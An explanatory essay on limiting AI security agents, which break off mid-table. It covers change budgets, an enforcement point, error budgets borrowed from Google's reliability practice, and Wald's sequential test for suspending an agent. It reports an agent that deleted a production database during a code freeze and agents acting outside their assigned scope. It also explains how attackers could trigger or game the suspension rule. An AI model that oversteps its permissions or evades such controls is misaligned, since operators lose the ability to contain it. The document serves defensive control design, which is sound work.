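# Change budgets and automatic suspension for AI agents that take security actions

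## What a change budget limits and what suspension does

A change budget is a software-enforced limit on the changes an automated system may make to other systems in a given period. Automatic suspension withdraws the system's power to make changes when it reaches such a limit or when a condition for acting safely no longer holds. Both can control AI agents that do security work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads information, chooses a step, calls a tool to carry it out, and reads the result before choosing again. Some security agents only sort alerts for staff. Others respond to alerts by isolating a machine (cutting it off from the network except for a connection to the security team's console), disabling a user's account, or changing a firewall rule. An autonomous security action is a defensive change of this kind that software makes without a person's approval.

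Speed is the usual reason for letting an agent act without a person's approval. Minutes matter when a computer is sending an organisation's files to an attacker, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a rule requiring approval for every isolation would not last long in practice. It proposes that an accountable person decide in advance by setting an "action envelope", a class of actions that the agent may take quickly, all reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. A change budget sets numerical limits on the actions in that envelope.

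But the agent also makes mistakes just as quickly. Wrongly isolating one laptop interrupts one employee's work for about an hour. If the agent mistakes a harmless feature shared by thousands of laptops for a threat, it can repeat the error thousands of times before the security desk has dealt with the first complaint.

On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies in five countries. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", to make it stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain, and to restrict its permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. They also want agents used only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out most autonomous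 containment, because cutting employees off from the network hardly fits that description. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which is aimed at defenders, is more permissive and accepts autonomous actions that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Neither document gives a figure for how narrow the scope should be or how many actions are too many.

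The question became more pressing the same year, when AI agents in several incidents acted on systems outside the scope their operators had assigned. OpenAI told members of Congress in a letter that its engineers were working on automated shutdown capabilities, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express as *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*.

### A budget for one agent

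This example uses invented figures. An organisation has 10,000 endpoints (the laptops, desktops and servers on its network). Its security agent investigates alerts from detection software on those machines and can respond only by isolating a machine or disabling an account. The agent's change budget has four kinds of limit.

| Limit | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Targets | Isolate 40 machines in any 60 minutes and 100 in any 24 hours; disable 20 accounts in any 60 minutes and 50 in any 24 hours |
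| Privilege | Isolate machines, disable accounts and reverse either action, nothing else; disable at most 2 administrator accounts in any 24 hours, and never the emergency accounts |
| Scope | Act on 9,400 of the 10,000 endpoints, leaving out 600 servers that run logins, payments and backups; isolate at most 10 machines of one department in any 60 minutes |
| Error rate | Make fewer than 3 wrong actions in any 7 days |

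The wording "in any 60 minutes" matters because a counter that reset on the hour would permit 40 isolations at 10:59 and another 40 at 11:00.

The limit on targets is not enough on its own because it treats all machines and accounts alike. Disabling an intern's account and disabling an administrator's each count as one, though the consequences differ a good deal. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses this with a single scale. Every resource has a weight between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the blast radius, meaning the systems and people that a wrong action can affect, and the infrastructure adds up the weights as the agent acts. This is compact, but an agent that has used little of its budget on small actions can use the remainder on a big one. Separate limits prevent this, and an operator can read them at a glance.

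Unlike the other three, wrong actions can't be counted when the agent acts. An analyst first has to examine the isolated laptop, find it healthy and record that finding, perhaps a day later. A limit on wrong actions therefore takes effect too late to stop a fast failure, though it catches an agent that is slowly getting worse. The limit of three is only a rough figure. A sound agent can take three wrong actions in a week by chance, so the right threshold has to be worked out statistically.

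### One request at the enforcement point

These figures don't limit an agent if they appear only in its instructions. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a July 2025 case in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when no one may change the software. The agent had acknowledged the instruction not to make changes, but nothing between it and the database enforced that instruction. Muruaga argues that "always ask before deleting" in a prompt is no substitute for a check outside the model. In his design, the infrastructure tracks the ceilings, and the agent cannot negotiate them.

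So the agent in the example sends each isolation request to an enforcement point, a separate component that can refuse it. The enforcement point holds the credentials needed to isolate a device, and the agent does not. Suppose that at 10:42 the agent asks to isolate a finance department laptop that appears to be sending files to an unknown server.

1. The enforcement point checks the preconditions, the facts that must hold at the moment of acting. The asset inventory is less than a day old and lists the laptop as a finance laptop, outside the 600 exempt servers. The detection software on it reported within the last five minutes. The alert is still open.
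2. It subtracts the cost of the action from every budget that applies. Before the request the agent had 12 isolations left for the hour, 55 for the day and 1 for the finance department. Afterwards it has 11, 54 and 0.
3. If any figure would go below zero, it refuses and subtracts nothing. The next finance laptop, two minutes later, runs into this: the hour and the day have room, the department has none, and all three counters stay where they are.
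4. It writes the intended action to a log, then sends the isolation command.
5. It checks with the detection console that the laptop really is off the network, since a console can accept a command that the laptop never carries out.
6. It records the outcome together with the evidence, so that an analyst can later judge whether the action was wrong.

Steps 2 and 3 form one indivisible operation. Either every subtraction happens or none does, and no other request can come between the check and the subtractions.

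The first step has to be repeated each time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check an agent's rights only at start-up and then keep relying on a stale "allow" decision. The order of the later steps comes from database engineering. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces reserving a quantity before anyone can use it to O'Neil's escrow method of 1986, and recording an action before performing it to the write-ahead logging of Mohan and colleagues in 1992. If the enforcement point crashes halfway, the log shows an intended action without an outcome, so someone knows which laptop to check. If the action were performed before it was recorded, a crash could leave a machine cut off with no record of the reason.

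When a controller sends a command and gets no reply, returning the unit to the budget after a few minutes can be unsafe. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that the controller cannot tell whether the action never happened or happened with the reply delayed, and waiting longer does not help. The unit has to stay counted as used until there is authoritative evidence that the action did not happen. A lack of response from a laptop is poor evidence, because a laptop that its owner has shut may carry out the command when it next wakes.

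Releasing a healthy laptop should not restore the unit of budget used to isolate it either. The employee has already lost the time, and an agent that isolated and released machines in a loop would never run out of budget. The release itself should use no budget, so that mistakes can be undone even when the budget is empty.

### Several agents and one last unit

Organisations often run several copies of an agent at once. Suppose three copies each try to disconnect a machine from the network at the same moment, when the hourly budget has only one action left. If checking the budget and subtracting from it are separate steps, all three copies read a balance of 1 and proceed, so three machines are disconnected instead of one.

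*Token Budgets* (2026) reports an experiment on this race, using a budget that counted money spent on model calls instead of counting machines. Three agents shared a cap of 60 units. All three passed the check before any of them had spent anything, and each then spent 23, for a total of 69. This happened in all 30 runs without a lock, and in none of the 30 runs with a lock around the check and a reservation made beforehand. The code without the lock looked correct, and the same pattern appears in 11 entries of the paper's catalogue of budget overruns. The result applies directly to security, since the race can occur whatever the budget measures.

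Overspending can also be hard to detect afterwards. If two copies of the counter lose contact, both can show one change remaining and both can allow it. When they synchronise again, they may agree on a remaining value of 0, which is valid even though two changes were made. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes the general problem. With a budget of 10, two agents that each track only their own spending can each spend 6 and stay within the limit by their own count. Further checks by either agent do not help, because neither can see the total.

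One remedy is a single ledger that checks the total whenever a copy of the agent draws on the budget. Another is to divide the budget beforehand into fixed shares. Four copies with 10 isolations each can never exceed 40 together, even if they cannot communicate. But if an attack concentrates on one site, the copy responsible for that site stops at 10 while the other 30 go unused. *Token Budgets* describes an extreme case, in which splitting a cap of 60 three ways left each agent with 20 when it needed an estimated 31. None of the three could start, though the undivided cap would have covered one of them. For an agent that answers alerts, the ledger is the better default, with fixed shares as a fallback when the ledger is unreachable.

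### The bound on damage

With counting in order, the budget gives a simple upper limit on what a faulty agent can do. Let B be the number of actions the budget allows, r the rate at which the agent acts, and T the time from the first wrong action until someone has noticed and stopped it. The number of wrong actions is then at most

min(B, r × T),

the smaller of the budget and the rate times the detection time.

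Suppose an update to the detection software makes a harmless program look like malware, and the agent starts isolating every machine that runs it, at 50 a minute. The security team needs 12 minutes to understand what is happening and stop it. Without a budget, the agent isolates 600 machines (50 × 12) in that time, or 6 percent of the organisation's machines. With the cap of 40, it stops after 48 seconds, at 0.4 percent, and the count stays there however long the team takes to respond. The agent stops even sooner if the machines are concentrated in a few departments.

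An agent that isolates 2 machines a minute isolates only 24 in 12 minutes, so it never reaches the cap. Budgets are useful where software acts much faster than people notice, and people can be slow even when an alarm works. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*, OpenAI's staff must pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. That rule concerns OpenAI's own models, and it is reasonable for people who have to read logs first. But an agent isolating 50 machines a minute would isolate 1,500 in those 30 minutes.

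The bound has some gaps. An hourly allowance refills, so an agent that waited for each refill could isolate 320 machines during an eight-hour night, though the daily allowance in the example would limit it to 100. The bound also counts actions without weighing their consequences, and isolating 40 reception computers does less harm than isolating 40 engineering workstations on the day of a release. The budget should limit what OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For the agent in the example, that requires estimating the harm from isolating the worst set of 40 machines among the 9,400.

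The more serious objection is that the cap also limits the agent when it is right. If real malware has reached 200 machines, the agent isolates 40 and leaves 160 to people, who work far more slowly. A lower cap reduces the damage a faulty agent can do but makes a real outbreak worse. No formula gives the right cap, because it depends on how often the organisation expects each of these events. A person can grant more units during an attack if someone is available to do so.

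### Refusal, advisory mode and full suspension

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, describes a budget as a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate or roll back. Reaching a limit is one way for the agent to lose its power to act. The agent should also lose that power under four other conditions, even if it has used none of its budgets, because whoever approved the limits relied on assumptions about the agent and its surroundings.

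- A precondition fails. One laptop missing from the inventory is a reason to refuse one request. If the whole inventory has not updated for two days, the agent can no longer tell a laptop from a payment server, and it should stop.
- The situation has drifted from the one for which somebody approved the limits. The organisation buys another firm and gains 2,000 endpoints, or the vendor replaces the model underneath the agent.
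- Telemetry is missing, that is, the logs and measurements from which the agent and its overseers know what is going on. A third of the endpoints may have stopped reporting.
- Permissions have accumulated. Staff add rights for one task after another and never remove them, until an agent approved for two operations can perform nine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sketch a procurement agent of this sort, with broad access that its owners reviewed only at deployment. A daily comparison of actual with approved rights would catch it.

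*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a working prototype of an enforcement point that covers part of this list. The prototype refuses a request if it cannot determine whether the agent's authority has been revoked, if the target system does not return its current state, or if the policy has changed since the request was approved.

A refusal affects only one request, and the agent carries on with the next alert. The system in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) can turn the refused request into a dry run, which shows what the change would have been, or pass it to a person.

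In advisory mode, the agent keeps investigating and proposes isolations, but a person carries out every one. This suits an agent that has reached its limit of 40 machines for the hour, since the forty-first proposal may be as sound as the fortieth and a person can judge it. Some designs have more levels; *The CASE Framework* (2026), for example, narrows an agent's autonomy step by step as it uses up its error allowance.

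In full suspension, the agent makes no changes or proposals, though its operators may let it keep reading and reporting. Full suspension is right when telemetry is missing or the model has changed, because the agent's proposals would be unreliable for the same reason as its actions. Human review may not catch the bad proposals. An analyst with forty to review at four in the morning may well approve them all, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists oversight fatigue as a risk of AI in defence.

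OpenAI points out that suspending an agent takes two operations, ending its task and revoking its credentials. Ending the task may leave another service holding a valid access token, and revoking the credentials does not stop work already under way. In the example, the enforcement point has to cancel queued isolations as well as refuse new ones. OpenAI also advises organisations to write down in advance the conditions for letting an agent resume. A person should make that decision, because an agent that could lift its own suspension could resume at any time.

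### When the check itself fails

All these controls run on computers that can fail. Suppose the ledger that holds the budgets stops responding when the agent is about to isolate a machine. Under the standard definitions, given in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a fail-closed policy denies the action when the checking system itself has an error, and a fail-open policy permits it. The paper adds a third state, "unevaluated", for actions on which the system reached no verdict. How these actions are logged affects the error budget. If the agent isolates ten machines during the outage, logging them all as correct makes its error rate look better than it is, while logging them as wrong gets the agent suspended for no reason. The paper also requires the denial to come before the action, because withholding the result of an action that has already run does not protect anyone from an irreversible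 change.

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) measures the trade-off between security and availability. When attackers forged telemetry, 18.4 percent of attacks got past a fail-open system and 1.3 percent got past a fail-closed one. Failing closed reduced availability by 8.2 percent because the system denied high-risk operations that it could not verify. When telemetry was omitted, 7.7 percent of attacks got through under either policy, and failing closed reduced availability by 11.5 percent without stopping any more attacks. This is probably because a system can fail closed only when it detects that telemetry is missing, and in this test it failed to detect 7.7 percent of the gaps.

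Failing closed is the cautious choice for most software, but less clearly so for a defensive agent, because attackers benefit when the defender stops working. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), which proposes a strictly fail-closed design, acknowledges that anyone able to cut agents off from the authority that vouches for them could halt every agent in the affected zone. It recommends redundant connections to that authority. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which is about robots, also acknowledges that its fail-closed default may itself cause failures in time-critical work.

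*AuthGuard-R* (2026), another paper on robots, offers a middle way in which ordinary actions fail closed, but a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping all motion or calling for help, stays available under a separate, narrow policy. Similarly, a security agent could always be allowed to release machines and page the person on call, and it could keep a reserve of five isolations that the ledger had subtracted from the 40 in advance. Because those five have already been subtracted, using them during an outage cannot push the total past 40. Any further isolations would wait for a person, so somebody has to be on call and have practised isolating machines by hand.

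## Google's error budget, and how many wrong actions should stop an agent

The example's limit, fewer than three wrong actions in any seven days, is not yet based on a calculation. Companies that run large online services have long faced a similar problem. They decide in advance how much a service may fail in a given period, and they stop changing the service once it has failed that much. Google calls this allowance an error budget and has published its reasoning and a sample policy.

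### The budget and the freeze

According to *(Un)Reliability Budgets* (Roth, 2015), the error budget was supposed to end arguments between Google's product developers and its site reliability engineers, who keep the services running. Google judged the developers largely on how quickly they released features and the engineers on how rarely the services failed. The two groups argued about how much to test and how often to release, and the better negotiator could win.

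*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability, describes the procedure that replaced the argument. Product managers set a service level objective (SLO), for instance the share of requests that a service should answer successfully in a quarter. The monitoring system, which neither group controls, measures the share that the service actually answers successfully. The budget is the amount of failure the objective allows, and developers may release new versions as long as some of it remains.

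Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) applies an error budget to an online game. If the target is 99.9 percent success and the game receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 requests may fail. If more than that failed in the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs, until the service is back within its objective. If a single incident uses more than 20 percent of the budget, the team must write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the count.

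The freeze works because changes cause roughly 70 percent of Google's outages, according to Thurgood. Stopping changes removes most sources of new failure, and players keep using the version they already have.

The budget's time window affects how long a freeze lasts. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, compare a budget that resets each calendar month with one that covers the last 30 days. Under the monthly reset, a freeze lasts weeks if a team exceeds its budget on day 1 but only a few days if it does so on day 28. They recommend the rolling window, and they would wait until a fifth of the budget has come back before lifting the freeze, so that the next small fault doesn't restart it. The example agent's limits already use rolling windows, so an attacker also has no reset date to wait for.

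### Burn rates and the shortage of events

A team can act before the budget is gone. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines the burn rate as how fast a service uses its budget, relative to the speed that would use up exactly all of it by the end of the window. At a burn rate of 10, a 30-day budget lasts three days. Google suggests paging an engineer when a service has used 2 percent of the budget in an hour or 5 percent in six hours, and opening a ticket at 10 percent in three days. Because 2 percent of 30 days is 14.4 hours, using that share of the budget in one hour is a burn rate of 14.4. The recommended alert also checks the last five minutes, so it stops soon after the errors do.

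This needs a lot of traffic. Google's own counterexample is a service with 10 requests an hour and a target of 99.9 percent. It may fail about seven requests in 30 days, so a single failure uses 13.9 percent of the budget and pages someone immediately. (Google gives the burn rate as 1,000, but an error rate of 10 percent against an allowance of 0.1 percent makes it 100.)

A security agent acts much less often than that. Suppose the example agent isolates machines or disables accounts 60 times in an ordinary week, and the organisation accepts a wrong-action rate of 1 percent. In four weeks the agent takes 240 actions and is allowed 2.4 errors. Google's hourly threshold would be about a twentieth of one error.

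For services with little traffic, Google suggests generating artificial requests, monitoring related services together, or using a longer window. A security team can similarly plant alerts whose right answer it knows, pool the records of several copies of the same agent, or use a longer window. But Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide a fault that only real users meet, and planted alerts can also hide a fault that occurs only with real alerts.

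### What a release freeze would do to a security agent

Thurgood's policy, copied word for word, would never stop the agent. Every isolation is supposed to fix a security problem, so the exemption for security fixes would cover everything the agent does.

Deleting the exemption causes the opposite problem, because a freeze would then stop urgent security work. People can still play a game that misses this week's update, but a compromised laptop may keep sending files to an attacker if nobody isolates it. The exemption exists for a similar reason, since delaying a patch leaves a known vulnerability open. So when a freeze stops a security agent, someone else has to take over its work. Advisory mode allows this if analysts are available to carry out the agent's proposals.

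Recovery also differs. During a release freeze, the game keeps answering requests, and its error rate shows whether it has improved. A suspended agent takes no actions, so it produces no such evidence. After four weeks its errors drop out of the rolling window and the count returns to zero, even if nobody has fixed anything. The agent should therefore resume only when the cause is known and it has a record of sound proposals in advisory mode, each judged by a person.

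An agent can stay within a budget that counts only wrong actions by doing nothing. Roth writes that Google takes no pride in greatly exceeding an objective, since doing so suggests that a team is taking too few risks. An agent with no errors in a year may be isolating only the most obvious cases, so the organisation needs a separate count of attacks the agent saw but did not act on.

### Which actions were wrong?

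The limit on an agent's error rate should be a percentage of its actions rather than of the alerts it receives, because employees lose their machines when the agent acts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large environment in which only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts had a link to real attacks. Suppose an agent there receives 10,000 alerts, of which one is real, and wrongly acts on 1 percent of the harmless ones. It isolates one compromised machine and about 100 healthy ones, so its errors amount to 1 percent of alerts but 99 percent of actions. To keep wrong actions at 1 percent of all actions in that environment, the agent could act on only about one harmless alert in a million. Most organisations filter alerts before an agent sees them, which makes this target easier to meet.

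Reviewers also have to decide which actions were wrong, and experts sometimes disagree. For *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated incidents, five security engineers labelled cases as real attacks or false alarms, and a second engineer reviewed each label. The two engineers disagreed on about 8 percent of cases before discussion. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but 8 percent is large compared with a 1 percent limit. If reviewers mark only 2 percent of sound actions as wrong, an agent with a true error rate of 1 percent appears to have a rate of about 3 percent.

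Some disputes are about definitions. For example, a blocked attack can reasonably be labelled either malicious or benign. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation for attacks. On seven tickets, the assistant's draft verdict was malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of the seven was a clear error by the assistant. The alert had linked to a malware sample as background, and the assistant mistook it for something found on the machine. In other cases, the analyst had read the same evidence but closed the ticket because the network had already blocked the traffic.

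*ADR* (2026) reports on the deployment of a system that detects attacks involving AI agents. Analysts judged 34 percent of its alerts to be true positives and 49 percent to be false positives, and used a third label, true but not malicious, for the other 17 percent. Most of that 17 percent came from the company's own security testers. Similarly, Thurgood's policy lets the game's developers keep working on features when penetration testers have used up the budget. If the agent isolated a tester's laptop, the action could use up harm points because it interrupted someone's work, but not count as an error of judgment.

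Someone outside the team that runs the agent should assign the labels. Thurgood's policy requires the team to work on reliability if mislabelled errors hid that the error budget had been exceeded. Similarly, when an analyst changes an old verdict, the software should recalculate the budget from the date of the action.

### Weighting harm and charging for actions without a verdict

Google's chapter contrasts a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The second fault justifies taking the service down, even if it affects fewer requests. Wrong security actions vary just as much in the harm they do, so the agent can have a second budget measured in harm points, with each wrong action weighted by its harm. The weights here are invented, and the people who own the affected systems should set the real ones before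 the agent starts.

| Wrong action | Points |
|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop, release it within an hour | 1 |
| Isolate one laptop for most of a working day | 4 |
| Disable an administrator's account | 10 |
| Isolate a machine on which a whole department depends | 20 |

The budget allows 20 points in any 28 days. A single mistake of the worst kind is enough to suspend the agent, as are 20 brief laptop isolations made in error.

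Actions still awaiting a verdict must use up some of the budget, or it will look healthy just after a burst of mistakes. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its verdict the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, because customers have to notice the charge. For a wrongly isolated laptop it may last a day, but a wrongly disabled account used only for month-end bookkeeping could go unnoticed for weeks, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an action was right.

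One workable rule charges each unjudged action a fraction q of its points:

points used = points of confirmed errors + q × points of unjudged actions.

Setting q at 5 percent, the error rate that the organisation would find unacceptable, is cautious but still lets the agent work. Suppose the agent has used 13 points by wrongly isolating three laptops for under an hour and wrongly disabling one administrator's account. Another 30 one-point actions await a verdict. Charging 5 percent of each adds 1.5 points, bringing the total to 14.5 of the 20-point budget. As verdicts come in, each provisional charge becomes zero or the full amount. After seven days without a verdict, the software charges the full amount, so that nobody can protect the agent by leaving cases open.

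The formula accounts for expected harm, but a bad day can be much worse. If verdicts arrive two days after the actions, the daily cap in the example would let the agent isolate 200 healthy machines before the first verdict. Switching the agent to advisory mode whenever 100 actions are awaiting verdicts would halve that number. It would also tie the agent's speed to that of the people checking it.

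The log needs to record when each action, any harm, and the suspension occurred. If it records only that harm occurred during a run, nobody can tell whether stopping the agent at a given step would have prevented it. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs of agents in a test environment and found that, without this timing, the highest harm rate they had to allow for rose by up to 2.5 times.

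### How much a clean record proves

Whether three errors a week is a sensible limit depends on how many actions the agent takes. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent makes three or more errors in about 2 percent of weeks if it takes 60 actions a week. If it takes 300, it reaches three errors in 58 percent of weeks, so the rule would suspend it in most weeks. The rule is also unreliable for detecting a high error rate at 60 actions a week, because an agent with a 5 percent error rate stays under the limit in about four weeks out of ten.

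A clean record takes longer to earn than most people would guess. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of no errors in n actions is (1 − p)^n. To claim a rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the organisation needs a record so long that an agent with a rate of exactly 1 percent would produce it at most 5 percent of the time:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

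That makes 299 clean actions, or about five weeks at 60 a week. With one error in the record, the requirement rises to 473.

The team has to decide beforehand when the count starts. If it restarts the count after every error and waits for 299 actions without one, an agent with a 1 percent error rate has a 5 percent chance of passing at each restart and will eventually pass. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes the same habit in teams that watch a reliability dashboard and release the agent when the number looks good enough. Certificates with a fixed sample size don't account for these repeated checks, so the paper constructs one that stays valid however often the team looks.

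A clean record is also weak evidence about kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for putting an upper limit on the chance of meeting a new kind of unsafe failure, so that testing can stop when that limit is low enough. In its basic form, the method assumes that test cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but attackers have no reason to keep to that distribution.

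### Wald's test

Waiting for 299 actions is too slow when an agent is plainly failing. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, updates the evidence after every action and stops as soon as it is strong enough to conclude that the agent is sound or that it is failing. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies this test to AI agents. When checking whether an agent still passes 90 percent of its trials or has dropped to 80, the sequential test needs about 52 trials on average if the agent is sound, compared with 109 for a test of fixed size.

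Suppose a wrong-action rate of 1 percent is acceptable for the security agent and a rate of 5 percent is not. The organisation accepts a 5 percent risk of suspending an agent whose rate is 1 percent, and the same risk of clearing one whose rate is 5 percent. After each verdict, the software calculates how much more likely the agent's record is at a 5 percent rate than at a 1 percent rate.

- A wrong action is five times as likely at the 5 percent rate (0.05 / 0.01), so it multiplies the ratio by 5.
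- A sound action is slightly less likely at that rate (0.95 / 0.99), so it multiplies the ratio by 0.9596.

The ratio starts at 1. The software suspends the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and it accepts the lower rate when the ratio falls to 1/19. These limits are Wald's boundaries, which are calculated from the two risks and also appear in Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing*.

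One error raises the ratio to 5 at most, which is below the 19 needed to suspend the agent. Two errors raise it to 25, and each sound action multiplies it by 0.9596. Two errors within the first 8 actions suspend the agent, because the ratio is 25 × 0.9596^6 = 19.5 after six sound actions and falls to 18.7 after a seventh. Three errors within the first 48 actions also suspend it, because 125 × 0.9596^45 = 19.5 and one more sound action brings the ratio below 19. With no errors, the ratio falls below 1/19 after 72 actions, since 0.9596^72 = 0.051 and 1/19 = 0.053.

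| Wrong actions so far | Suspend if they fall within the first | Accept the lower rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 72 actions |
| 1 | never | 112 actions |
| 2 | 8 actions | 152 actions |
| 3 | 48 actions | 192 actions |
| 4 | 88 actions | 232 actions |

Between the two columns, the agent keeps working and the test continues. If the agent makes errors at its 5th and 30th actions, the ratio after the second error is 7.9 and the agent keeps working. A third error at the 45th action brings the ratio to 22, and the agent stops.

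Accendo Reliability, an engineering site, uses the same 1 and 5 percent rates in a factory inspection example, with the second risk at 10 percent, and writes the boundaries as two straight lines. With both risks at 5 percent, the agent is suspended once its errors reach 1.78 plus 0.025 for every action taken. An agent with a true error rate of 2.5 percent, equal to the slope of that line, would, on average, drift towards neither verdict. The sound agent that careless reviewers made look like a 3 percent agent would drift towards suspension, which shows how harmful mislabelling is.

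By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 107 actions on average to reach a decision on an agent with a 1 percent error rate, and about 64 on one with a 5 percent rate. The stated risks are also approximate, because a single error can carry the ratio well past the boundary. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau research report, covers computing such tests exactly.

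Accepting the lower rate after 72 clean actions means only that this record is much more likely if the agent's true rate of wrong actions is 1 percent than if it is 5 percent. An agent with a true rate of 3 percent has an 11 percent chance of producing the same record. At 95 percent confidence, 72 clean actions show that the rate is below about 4.1 percent, and it takes 299 to show that it is below 1 percent.

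Late verdicts distort the test if the software enters them in the order they arrive. Complaints about wrong isolations come quickly, while confirmations of sound ones wait for an analyst. Suppose 2 of the first 50 actions were wrong and only those two verdicts have arrived. The ratio is 25, and the agent stops. With all 50 verdicts, and at most one of the errors among the first 8 actions, the ratio would be about 3.5. A reasonable compromise is to put the agent in advisory mode based on the early count, then use the completed record to decide whether it stays there.

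### How attackers and changed conditions break the test

The multiplication assumes that verdicts are independent of one another and that the error rate stays constant. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a standard for factory inspection, likewise requires product faults to occur randomly and independently, and its plans are intended mainly for stable processes.

Security actions often share a cause. If the agent isolates laptops in groups of ten because of the same file, it is usually right about all ten or wrong about all ten. Its 299 clean actions then amount to about 30 independent ones, which support a claim that its error rate is below 9.5 percent instead of below 1 percent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives the extreme case, in which each task on its own has the promised success rate but all of them succeed or fail together, so the guarantee no longer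 holds. It helps to group actions by cause, so that ten wrong isolations from one faulty detection rule count as one error in Wald's test. All ten would still use up harm points.

An attacker can exploit the suspension rule. Planting a harmless file that looks like malware on two laptops may cause two early errors and stop the agent before the real attack begins. A suspension should therefore raise an alert, and analysts should check for signs that somebody caused it. An intruder could also place obvious malware on a few machines already under the intruder's control and let the agent isolate them, so that the agent's record looks good when it later makes mistakes.

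Conditions can also change without any attacker, and a long clean record then delays detection. If the software never resets the ratio, an agent with 500 clean actions would have to make 15 errors in a row before the ratio reached 19. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports a similar problem with its own certificate. After it was issued, the certificate stayed in force while the testers made the process fail 340 times in a row, because it certified the earlier record and did not check for a later decline.

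Resetting the ratio to 1 after each acceptance limits the credit an agent can build up, but it also means that every round carries a new risk of suspending a sound agent. With the averages above, a sound agent would be suspended about once in 2,000 actions, or about every eight months. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends Wald's ratio with change-point detection, a family of methods for detecting when a rate shifts partway through a record.

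All of this depends on verdicts, and checks that work without them miss some changes. Solozobov simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without verdicts on about 590,000 card transactions. Monitoring the inputs caught every shift in the kind of transaction arriving. It missed the change when different transactions became fraudulent but the transactions looked the same as before, which is what fraudsters try to achieve. A security agent faces the same problem when an intruder uses an administrator's normal tools.

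An agent can also use its error budget before acting. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) starts from a declared allowance of wrong actions and lets a group of language models act only where similar past cases indicate enough reliability; otherwise a person decides. On four sets of reasoning questions, the method used 9 to 12 percent of the allowance. On two harder sets, it passed questions to people. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about how similar the cases are, and any failure of those assumptions adds to the possible error rate. The margin for such failures would have to be larger in security, where an attacker can choose the cases an agent sees.

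### When managers override the freeze

Google's chapter mentions in passing that the error budget depends on the reliability team having the authority to stop launches. Managers with a deadline will try to get round a freeze, so sceptics conclude that the budget is only advice.

Hilton and colleagues at Google concede that a company with a major conference coming up may need to release certain features, however unreliable the service has been. They propose a "silver bullet", a rare right for product managers to override the freeze, with a postmortem after each use. They also report that the week after a freeze over Black Friday or New Year is unusually full of failures, because all the delayed changes reach users together.

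In *Applying the Escalation Policy*, Tipton and Bramley (2018) describe a policy that often lets releases continue after the error budget is spent. In one of their scenarios, half of all requests fail for an hour, and these failures plus ordinary errors exhaust the 30-day budget. Releases still continue if the team has found the cause and considers it rare or repaired. The reliability team blocks releases only when the budget is gone and the cause is still unknown. If the 90-day budget also runs out, the reliability team asks senior executives for more engineers.

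GitLab, which hosts software projects, allows a team 20 minutes of unavailability in 28 days under its *Engineering Error Budgets* policy. A team that exceeds this must put reliability ahead of new features, and after three months over budget it may face further restrictions. An important business goal can justify a temporary exception. GitLab's table of exceptions lists one team, whose target it lowered from 99.95 to 99.79 percent, raising the team's allowance from 20 minutes to about 85. The entry states the reason and a review date of 30 April 2026.

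So overrides do happen, though we can't tell from one entry how often, or whether they do harm. GitLab makes them visible by requiring a product director and a senior infrastructure manager to approve each exception, and the request must explain what is using up the budget. This is more realistic than a rule without exceptions, which people would break informally.

With a security agent, the pressure can go either way. An executive whose laptop it isolated before a board meeting may want it switched off, and an understaffed security team may want it back on before anyone knows what went wrong. A policy with tiers gives both a procedure:

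| Trigger | Response | Who may override it |
|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed wrong action | An analyst looks for the cause within a day; the agent continues | Nobody needs to |
| 20 harm points used, or 100 actions without a verdict | Advisory mode | The head of security operations, for up to 24 hours |
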